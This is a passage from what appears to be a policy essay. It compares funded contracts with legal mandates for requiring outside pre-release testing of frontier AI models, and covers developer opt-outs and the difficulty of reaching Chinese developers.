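Contracts can be more detailed than laws and quicker to update. A funder can change the next contract when a test becomes outdated, while a legislature may take years to change a law unless it has given a regulator that power. But a mandate doesn't need a baseline, which is probably the hardest of these terms to get right.

Contract terms bind only the developers that sign, and a company with revenue of $20 billion loses little by refusing $16 million. A funder could offer more, or pay nobody until every frontier developer has signed, but the second approach would let any one company block the scheme. Foreign developers are even harder to include. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside tests of Chinese models before release, and Chinese law requires government approval before "important data" leaves the country. An American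 mandate could cover a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but would have little power over one that does not.
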